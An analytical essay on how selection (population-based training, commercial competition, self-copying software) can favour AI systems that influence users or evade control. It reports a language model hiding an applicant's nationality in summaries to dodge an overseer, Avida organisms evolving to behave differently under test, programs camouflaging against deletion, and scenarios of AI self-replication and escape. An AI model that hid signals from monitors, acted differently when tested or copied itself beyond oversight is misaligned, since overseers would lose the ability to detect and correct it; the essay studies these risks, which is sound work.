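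Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They give N learners N copies of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to the next copy. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives after it. Since the outer loop ranks learners against one another, helping the next arrival is a disadvantage. If N is larger than the number of steps between comparisons, the outer loop compares the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has improved.

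In the unit tests, this reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and all the Q-learners that had sometimes cooperated now learned to defect. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed on the simulated news site, where it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed under selection. Krueger and colleagues thought the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the site start out identical but develop different audiences, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

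Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They found that context swapping reduced the drift in users' preferences at first, but eventually made it larger than it would have been without swapping. Constant moves between audiences slowed the recommenders' learning, but experience with many audiences later made them more accurate. Swapping also weakens the incentive without removing it. With 20 copies of the site, a recommender returns to its first audience after 20 steps and can benefit from whatever it did to them.

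Farquhar and colleagues preferred to change the score. Their method, a path-specific objective, gives a system no credit for results it achieves by altering some protected part of the world. In their example, a machine fetching an ice cream earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for the short one. A person is standing in the way on the short path, and the machine could push the person into the river. The method calculates the reward for each action as though the person had stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the machine goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the machine may take the short path.

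For the news site, they scored each recommender as if its users' preferences had never changed, or had developed under random recommendations. They left the inner loop alone and changed only the scores that the outer loop compared. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary selection, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. This is good evidence that the outer loop's scores caused part of the original drift.

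A recommender can change users' preferences even without an incentive to do so. One that chose articles at random still changed its users' preferences somewhat, because the simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a different simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences toward one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

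### From toy learners to current models

Selection can favour influence over the world in a real system only if four conditions hold. The model's earlier outputs must change something that affects its later score, and the change must last until the outer loop makes its comparison. The benefit must go mostly to the model that caused it, which context swapping prevents. And at least one model in the group must already behave this way by chance, often enough for its advantage to stand out from the noise. The toy experiments meet these conditions because Krueger and colleagues built them to. Nobody appears to have repeated the unit tests with a population of language models, but current training methods can be checked against these conditions.

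Population-based training has helped produce systems that play the video game StarCraft II at grandmaster level, but developers have made little use of it for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues ran one of the first systematic studies of this use in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train eight copies of a small open model at a time on tasks such as logic puzzles and running errands through simulated apps. A copy that fell well behind the best switched to a stronger copy's weights and some of its settings.

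On the puzzles, with well-chosen settings, selection raised average accuracy only from 75.4% to 77.6%. With poor settings, separate training runs fell to 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%. Copying weights was an important part of the population's advantage. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues trained fresh models separately with the settings the population had found, but these models did not catch up with the population.

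The outer loop was powerful, and it acted directly on the weights, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. But it scored the models on a fixed set of held-out tasks. A model's answers to earlier puzzles could not make the held-out ones easier, so there was no incentive to influence later tasks. The same is true when a developer trains a dozen models and keeps the one that does best on a fixed test.

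In *PopuLoRA*, Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four "teacher" models to write programming problems and four "student" models to solve them. A teacher got a higher reward the more often its student failed, but no reward if the student always failed. Every 10 steps, the outer loop replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or mixtures of the best models. The students' success rate repeatedly fell as the teachers found harder problems and rose as the students caught up.

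Here a model's outputs do affect its later score, because students learn from the problems that teachers set. In principle, a teacher could score well by setting problems that teach its students little and leave them easy to defeat. The training procedure partly guards against this by repeatedly changing which teacher faces which student, so a teacher that leaves a student weak also helps rival teachers. Castanyer and colleagues studied problem difficulty and benchmark scores, so their results don't show whether any teacher drifted toward setting unhelpful problems.

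Some developers use a population in place of gradient descent. Evolution strategies make many variants of a model by adding small random changes to its parameters, then score each variant, with the aim of raising the average score (*Beyond the Best Guess*, 2026). In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues trained all the parameters of billion-parameter language models this way. They found these models less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, than models trained with reinforcement learning. Evolutionary methods are therefore not especially dangerous in themselves. The danger depends more on whether the score includes the model's own effects on the world.

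The same point applies when there is no population. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a short horizon. The reward for each step depends on its immediate result and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not on the actual later results. In one test, a model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality helped to predict repayment, but the model was not supposed to use it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its summary for use in its later decision, while training with the short horizon did not.

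The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result of the task, using a frozen model to make the decision. The hidden signal came back, this time in the positive or negative tone of the summary. The training was still myopic in form, but the score now included later consequences. By the same reasoning, a developer could reintroduce the incentive by training several models with short horizons and keeping the one with the best long-term results, though the study did not test this.

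Outer loops that score long-term results are already in commercial use. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tunes its recommendation systems. The company assigns random groups of users to different versions of a system, measures outcomes such as how much people use the product, and fits a statistical model to the results to choose which versions to try next. The versions do not reproduce, so this is not evolution. The long experiments last about two weeks because early results can mislead. In one experiment, the version that did best on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

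This arrangement meets most of the conditions. Each version has its own group of users, so a version that changes their habits in a way that increases use raises its own score. The recommender's inner training may be entirely myopic, predicting only the next click, while the outer loop rewards the effects of two weeks of its recommendations on users. Feng and colleagues do not claim that users' tastes changed, and results can shift over two weeks for more ordinary reasons, such as novelty wearing off or less active users arriving later. The loop also adjusts only a modest number of settings, such as how much weight to give each prediction when ranking posts. It can favour a version that makes people easier to engage, but it cannot copy the recommender's learned parameters from one version to another as population-based training does.

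## Selection by developers and buyers

Meta uses two-week experiments to choose between versions of one recommender. On a larger scale, companies choose which models to release, build on and withdraw, and customers choose which ones to pay for. A model that sells well stays in service longer, runs on more computers and has more influence on the design of its successors. Its traits can therefore spread, even if nobody meant them to.

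### Competition between companies

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that this process amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. On his account, AI development easily meets Lewontin's three conditions without any model having to copy itself. Companies adapt models to many jobs, so the models vary. They base new models on old ones, or at least reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked, so later models resemble earlier ones. Customers adopt some models much more widely than others.

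Hendrycks's case for selfishness starts with competition between firms. A firm whose staff check every decision its AI makes will lose business to a faster rival that has stopped checking. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it should usually earn more. A system that a firm depends on for its daily operations is also harder to switch off than one that is easy to replace, so it tends to last longer.

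"Selfish" here describes what a trait does, whatever the motive. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the habit spreads even though the lion knows nothing about genes. Animals mainly help relatives and partners who return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead advanced AI to help people. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* treats selfishness as the default, with systems "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing".

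Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly, because many generations of software could pass within one human generation. Commercial selection is much slower at present. If a developer picks the best of eight candidate models, the choice supplies at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). Ten such choices supply at most 30 bits, less than it takes to store four characters of plain text. That is far too little to build a complicated ability, such as deceiving an auditor, from nothing, but plenty to make an existing trait more common. For now, then, buyers and developers mostly choose among traits that training has already produced.

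### Who controls the copying

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are only minimum conditions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animals score high on most of these. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but don't vary.

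AI development also differs greatly from the evolution of wild animals. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so models don't descend in separate lineages, and engineers often replace a whole design at once where evolution would make many small changes. But Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. People choose which variants to try and which to keep, with some idea of what the results will be.

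One test biologists use for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Farmers decide which cows breed, so cows are domesticated. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. Language models pass easily, since OpenAI's staff decided what to build after GPT-4. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

Dogs vary, they pass on their temperaments, and some leave more puppies than others, so dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. But people often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result.

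Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of "natural selection". The broad sense covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding, while the narrow sense covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks shows that AI development is natural selection in the broad sense, then predicts selfishness from the effects of blind selection on wild animals. He had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but say it is crucial to which traits will spread.

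This objection defeats the general inference from selection to selfishness. It is weaker against the example of the two firms, because the second firm wants an agent that breaks the law profitably. That part of Hendrycks's argument is about what developers are paid to produce, and it doesn't depend on evolutionary theory.

Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, and these dogs can endanger even their owners. If an army kept only the most lethal of its AI systems, those systems would also count as domesticated.

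### When safety sells

Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines need passengers to trust them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although early critics expected competing suppliers to cut corners on safety. Regulation, legal liability and customers' preferences can all push a market toward safety.

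Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inside of a neural network. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why the differences would favour instinctive selfishness.

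AI also differs from aviation in who suffers when something goes wrong. Airline passengers are the customers, so they have good reason to avoid a dangerous airline. If an AI marketing agent wins sales by posting false reviews of a competitor's product, its buyer benefits and other people are harmed. Customers won't select against that behaviour unless it harms them too, through legal penalties or bad publicity. Aviation's record is therefore more reassuring about AI that harms its users than about AI that harms third parties on its users' behalf.

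### What testing can miss

In the abstract of their April 2026 paper, reprinted by The Living Library as *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios, much like domestication and blind selection. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as it might among programs that copy themselves. They worry mainly about the ecosystem scenario, but they don't trust breeding either.

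One reason Müller and colleagues give is that breeders can judge a complicated system only by its outward behaviour. In their July reply to Boudry, they say this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations. The chance that the disastrous behavior never appears in testing is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the released model has 10 million conversations a day, it will behave this way about 100 times a day.

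In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders selected dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics, but grants that judging AI by its surface features is "not without risk".

Selective breeding does not always produce safe results. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeding has often produced poisonous plants, because crossing varieties reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders could discover such a mistake in one field before planting the variety everywhere. A company can release a model to millions of people on the same day, and any defect in the model will be present in every copy.

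Hendrycks raised the possibility that a more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well during it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

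The circularity matters only if selection has to explain where the bad trait came from. The trait might come from training or imitation instead, and selection would then determine which forms of it survive. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 90 are honest, eight mislead people clumsily and two mislead them subtly. If testers catch all the clumsy ones and neither of the subtle ones, the share of misleading models falls from 10% to about 2%, but the testers can't detect the ones that remain.

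### Breeding for intelligence

The other reason for distrusting breeders is what they select for. A caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the April paper, says that animal and plant breeders selected traits that don't affect human control. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and the announcement warns that this will make systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

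"More able" is hard to dispute, since a system that is better at planning and at predicting people would be better at escaping if it tried. Boudry rejects "more likely", arguing that greater ability doesn't bring an urge to dominate, and again cites the chess programs. But developers now select language models for ability across many tasks, some of which involve understanding people or finding weaknesses in software, so greater ability can matter for control even if their inclination to use it stays the same.

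The caption also understates what breeders did. They selected dogs for obedience and cattle for docility, traits that directly make the animals easier to control. This supports Boudry's argument because it means people can select for usefulness and control at the same time. AI companies do this when they train models to follow instructions as well as to solve problems.

Whether developers can keep selecting for both usefulness and controllability depends on how the two goals conflict. Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between them, which they expect to make the risk worse. For example, a model that asks permission before every risky step is easier to control, but it finishes fewer tasks when its user isn't there to answer. A customer comparing it with a model that asks less often will see the unfinished tasks immediately, but may see the benefit of caution only after a rare accident.

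People can also control which AI systems reproduce without selecting for obedience. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of programming agents, and an agent's scores on coding tests largely determine whether it is used to produce further versions. Boudry classes this as domestication because people chose the tests, which is correct if domestication means that people control reproduction. But the tests measure coding skill, so they would favour an obedient agent over a disobedient one only if obedience helped it fix bugs.

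### Many breeders

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues objected in their April paper that Boudry and Friederich had assumed central control, when hobbyists, businesses and criminals may all select for different things. Even if the developer selects for docility, a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

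Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs without a central plan, often without thinking about it. Dogs developed in many directions because these people had different preferences. Boudry expects diversity among the people selecting AI to make a single selfish type less likely. When someone breeds a model to be addictive, the harm comes from a human wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

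This is a good reply to the claim that open publication amounts to blind evolution. The argument from diversity is weaker. Dogs vary widely in size and coat, but nearly all of them are attached to people because nearly all breeders wanted that. Similarly, if thousands of businesses adapt models for different purposes but all want customers to return, their models could all develop whatever traits bring customers back.

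It is also hard to say when many breeders become an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

### Why buyers choose agents

Buyers can also change what kind of system companies make. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, for two reasons.

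The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose a person's approval takes up a share h of the time a task needs, and software speeds up everything else by a factor of s. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human approval takes half the time a task needs, making the software ten times faster makes the whole task only about 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast software could only double the speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval can't compete. As the software improves, approval accounts for a larger share of the delay, and removing the person becomes more tempting.

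People may also stop adding anything useful. When human players first teamed up with chess programs, the humans chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also rarely want advice for its own sake. A person who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often rather not drive at all.

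Gwern's second reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. Suppose a program must find, to within 0.001, the point between 0 and 1 at which the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If the labelled points are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples. If the program can choose which points are labelled, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached.

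Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also leaves out the harm from mistakes the agent makes while learning, which is why a hospital might prefer a program that only recommends a dose.

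The economic argument bears directly on whether tools will remain in use, but the argument from learning is less relevant because Gwern counts so many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine. A program that selects the most informative examples to have labeled can finish its training as an ordinary classifier that only returns information, and AlphaGo's moves changed nothing outside the game. Choosing what to learn from is a kind of agency, but it doesn't have to involve producing answers for their effects on the world.

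Gwern's forecast about buyers has held up fairly well. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for tasks like filling in forms and ordering groceries, and that July it added similar abilities to ChatGPT. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes a file, but users can turn these requests off with an option labeled as dangerous. That option suggests that some customers find human approval as much of a bottleneck as Gwern predicted.

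The companies that sell these agents still sell chatbots that mostly answer questions. Engineers made the agents by connecting models to browsers and command lines, and the companies advertised the result. None of them was a tool that began acting without its developers' knowledge, and this route from tool to agent requires no hidden tendency in the model.

Selection by developers and buyers could still affect the tools that remain. To sell good agents, companies train models on long tasks and reward them for results. If a company then uses the same model in its chatbot, habits from that training may carry over to conversations where the user only wants an answer.

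### Selection for pleasing people

Drexler agrees that selection acts on AI systems, and compares it to the breeding of domestic animals. In *The Resource Frame*, he says that selection favours systems that are useful and pleasing to people, so he doesn't expect it to produce creatures that fight for survival. He thinks the more serious danger is that developers will get what they select for. Social media companies selected their algorithms for engagement, and Drexler blames the results for addiction and polarisation, although the algorithms had no aims of their own.

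Financial incentives push chatbots in the same direction. The blogger aphyr points out that advanced language models are extremely expensive to train and run, so their developers are under great pressure to attract and keep paying customers. One way to do this is to make the models engaging, or even flattering.

Many ChatGPT users found the model GPT-4o warm and encouraging. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the service. Users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. Users' attachment to GPT-4o thus kept it in service longer and influenced its successor's manner.

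The GPT-4o episode looks like what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. Boudry and Friederich mention this as a middle case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. This explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to have been trying to save itself.

Boudry would say that talk of manipulation adds nothing here, just as it adds nothing to say that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. That is a reasonable objection to calling the model selfish, but a system can have a tendency to act on the world without being selfish. If OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer manner because users had missed it in GPT-4o, then GPT-5 answers as it does partly because of the effect such answers have on people. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning about the thermostat, the system that adapted was the model together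 with the company adjusting it.

A warmer tone is a mild example, and many users wanted it. The same process could favour a chatbot that discourages people from ending a conversation or from asking a friend instead, if those habits kept customers paying. Even weak selection could do this, since a developer choosing between a few finished versions could make such a habit standard in a single release. But users' attachment to a model doesn't protect it indefinitely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when, by its own count, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

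## Selection among AI systems that copy themselves

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it controlled the computers the model ran on. If AI programs could start copies of themselves on computers that nobody supervised, a program could spread even if nobody liked it or knew it was there. Müller and colleagues expect this ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, as selfish copying has done even in very simple digital systems.

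### Survival as the only test

The system that copies itself would probably be an agent, meaning a model and the files around it, such as its instructions, memory and any tools it has written. A copy inherits whichever of these are copied with it. Copies diverge when they rewrite their instructions, store different memories or retrain some of their weights. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of Müller and colleagues' April paper, explains why such agents could evolve faster than animals. A copy can inherit what its parent learned and borrow working code from unrelated programs, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another.

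Selection among programs that copy themselves doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as success. Suppose each program in a population of 1,000 makes one copy of itself every week, and administrators then find and delete half of the programs, so the population stays the same size. If one program happens to store its files under a dull, official-looking name, and administrators delete only 40% of its line as a result, that line grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each week. After 38 weeks it outnumbers all the others. The name spreads because it works as camouflage, even if nothing in the program represents that reason.

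In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. They say that any attempt at control that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to get around it. That is true, but imperfect control can still work. If the administrators deleted 80% of ordinary programs and 70% of camouflaged ones, the camouflaged line would do better than the rest and would still shrink by 40% a week. It would die out unless a much better disguise turned up first. Vaccination never reached everyone, but it got rid of smallpox. (Boudry mentions smallpox for the opposite reason, as the only infectious disease that people have managed to eradicate.)

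Selection may not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve without reproducing if its members' interactions with the environment affect which variants remain. On this view, a group of agents that ran for years and kept rewriting themselves could evolve because some were harder to switch off. But without copying or borrowing, a trait that helped one agent last would stay with that agent, so I expect this kind of selection to produce much less adaptation.

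### Parasites in Tierra

The best-known experiment with self-copying programs is Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes putting a single hand-written program of 80 instructions into a block of memory with room for about 60,000. The program measured itself, reserved some free memory, copied its instructions there, and repeated the process in an endless loop (Ray, 1995). The simulator gave each program a little processor time in turn and made occasional random errors. When the memory filled up, the simulator removed programs, generally starting with the oldest.

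Ray did not score the programs. He thought selection by a preset score could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms could not "invent their own fitness functions".

Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. These were mutant programs that had lost their copying instructions and copied themselves by running a neighbour's. They could do this because a jump instruction in Tierra contains a short pattern instead of an address, and the simulator searches outward through memory for the nearest match, which may lie inside a neighbouring program. Programs could run each other's code, although they could not write over each other's memory. Since the parasites were shorter, they took less time to copy.

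Ray's later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes what followed. Some programs became immune to the parasites, and some parasites then got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then appeared, used the parasites to reproduce, and drove them extinct. The survivors evolved a form that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups. Meanwhile, programs that copied themselves without help became much more efficient. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

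The ancestor was a short list of instructions with no model of its surroundings and no aim in any ordinary sense. Its descendants were also short lists of instructions with no such model, yet some had traits that existed only because of their effects on other programs. This is strong evidence that selection among self-copying programs can produce exploitation and defence from a program that does neither. Ray wrote the copying instructions by hand, so the experiment gives no evidence that a program will start copying itself.

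It is also unclear how well results from Tierra carry over to real computers. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated machine partly so that no evolving program could escape. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, calling it brittle because almost any random change breaks the program. He gave Tierra's language only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached to them, so that random changes would break programs less often.

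AI systems may be less brittle than computer viruses. A neural network usually still works after small random changes to its weights, which is why developers can train one with evolution strategies. A language model can also deliberately rewrite a program and test the result, so improvements don't have to come from random errors. Brittleness has probably helped keep computer viruses from evolving, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that agents that can program won't evolve.

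### Playing dead in Avida

Avida is a later system in which programs also copy themselves, but they earn extra processor time by doing small calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one about Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida. Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with high mutation rates, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

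Whenever an organism mutated, Ofria's system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then started to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs to the organisms' calculations, and the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

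Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still crept up. Some organisms now did the rewarding calculations only sometimes, at random. One that did them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could then outbreed its rivals. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had.

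These programs could not have understood that anyone was testing them. Mutations produced various responses to the inputs, and Ofria's test removed the organisms whose responses exposed them. So a population can come to behave deceptively even if neither its members nor the program it started from intended to deceive. An observer can win such a contest, as Ofria did, but he could see every organism and pause them all, which nobody could do with programs loose on the internet.

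### Copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that could already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in the very simple programming language used, so most of each program did nothing.

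In each round, the system picked programs in pairs, joined each pair into one 128-byte string, ran it, cut it in half and put both halves back. A running program could change any part of the joined string, including its partner and itself, and programs received no score or reward.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup of programs within about 16,000 rounds. Only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so the self-copiers rarely came from the initial noise. They also appeared about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs kept modifying themselves and each other.

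Some of the same researchers have since changed their minds about that. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier when it first appears, long before it takes over. Running the soup produced the first one after about 5 million programs on average. Generating completely random strings took about 29 million, but making half the bytes instructions reduced this to about 450,000, and one further small adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Interaction between programs lets self-copiers spread, but it is not an especially good way of finding them. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

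This is a very clear case of copying that began without an aim. Nobody wrote the copier or rewarded it, and it became common only because it made more of itself. In a related experiment, which used a different programming language and one long shared strip of memory, successful copiers tended to carry a long stretch of useless code before the working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this padding protected them, because the computer started running code at random places and a copier usually failed if it was started in the middle.

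Self-copiers don't arise in every language, though. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose in either version after billions of executions. There are 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, different strings of 25 bytes, so chance alone would almost never produce a particular one. When the researchers put in a copier by hand, it often took over the whole soup quickly.

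The weights of a large language model fill many gigabytes, so nothing like one will assemble itself by accident. But an agent that can already use a computer doesn't need such an accident, because operating systems come with a command for copying files. The experiments with random code therefore show more about how self-copying code spreads than about how AI would begin to copy itself.

### Would a self-sustaining AI protect its hardware?

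Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write about AI safety, extend the argument from software to machines. They consider an AI that could sustain itself entirely without human help, running the mines, factories and power plants it depended on. They argue that even a single system with a single purpose would consist of an enormous number of parts that were not all alike. Any variation in code or hardware that helped these parts last, or led to more of them being made, would become more common.

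Machines and people need different conditions. People need food, water and breathable air, while chips are made from silicon melted at about 1,400°C and, once made, are hard, inert and don't need oxygen. Ellen and Landry conclude that a self-sustaining AI would gradually converge on changing the world to suit its hardware, whatever its designers had wanted, and that this would be lethal to people.

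Müller and colleagues give cyanobacteria as a similar case from the history of life. Without any plan to do so, the bacteria added so much oxygen to the atmosphere that much of the planet became hostile to the organisms that were there first.

One objection is that software doesn't mutate as DNA does. A computer can calculate a short code, called a checksum, from a file before and after copying it, and discard the copy if the codes differ. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of passing, which is effectively zero. An AI could use this method to keep its goals unchanged through any number of copies, so selection would have no variation to act on.

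Ellen and Landry agree that computers can easily correct copying errors. They expect new code to come mostly from the system's own computation, because a system that learns is always changing itself. This is a fair reply, since a checksum can confirm that a copy matches the original but can't show whether a newly learned routine is harmless. Still, a system could keep learning about the world without changing its goals or its rules for accepting new code. For the argument to work, harmful changes would have to get past those rules and build up faster than the system corrected them. Ellen and Landry believe there are limits to how well any such control can work. That is surely true, but imperfect control can still be good enough, just as our imperfect defences against cancer usually work for decades.

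I also think the argument moves too quickly from lasting to spreading. A hard drive that outlasts its neighbours doesn't make copies of itself. If a factory builds every replacement from the same blueprint, the new drives will be no more durable than the old ones unless something adds the surviving drive's features to the blueprint. Engineers make such changes on purpose, and an AI might too, but it would then be choosing which features to keep and could consider more than durability.

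The argument starts with an AI that already runs its own mines and factories. It is about what such a system might become, and it gives no reason to expect a question-answering program to develop the same way.

### How close is it?

Both sides of this debate see a danger in AI systems that can copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich, who reject the idea that AI companies are breeding selfish machines, accept that AI reproducing in the wild without human supervision could be a grave danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls many scenarios of AI catastrophe "astronomically implausible", but warns against giving agents the power to replicate, because selection could then give them values that conflict with ours.

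They disagree about how near such a situation is. Müller and colleagues had asked whether we were approaching a "Wuhan moment". In a commentary published in the summer of 2026, Boudry called their assessment "overstated". He objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been under human control.

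A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs breed without human help but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people shaped. Escaped AI might likewise keep much of its training. That seems right for the first few generations. Later, whether a trained habit lasted would depend on whether it got in the way of copying. Tierra's programs shrank from 80 instructions to 22 by losing whatever they could do without. Similarly, an agent that stopped to ask permission before each copy would leave fewer copies than one that had lost the habit.

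Müller and colleagues replied in July that the reported self-copying by AI systems did not result from evolution but did make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They also worried that an AI able to deceive people could use its influence over them to gain further abilities, including self-replication.

They had been more cautious in their April paper, writing, according to The Brighter Side of News, that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that people still did all the maintenance. Both statements can be true, because copying a program is the easy part of self-replication. A copied agent also needs a computer powerful enough to run it, someone to pay for the electricity, and a way to avoid detection or recover from it. For evolution to begin, its copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, over many generations. I don't think the reports of self-copying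 come close to showing all this, though they do show that one obstacle is gone.

Müller and colleagues say that we shouldn't wait for proof. They appeal to the precautionary principle, as adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, and argue that if experts consider the collapse of society a possible outcome, policy should address the worst case. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, kept people burning fossil fuels, and the air pollution killed tens of thousands. But he endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides are close to agreement on the most important practical question.

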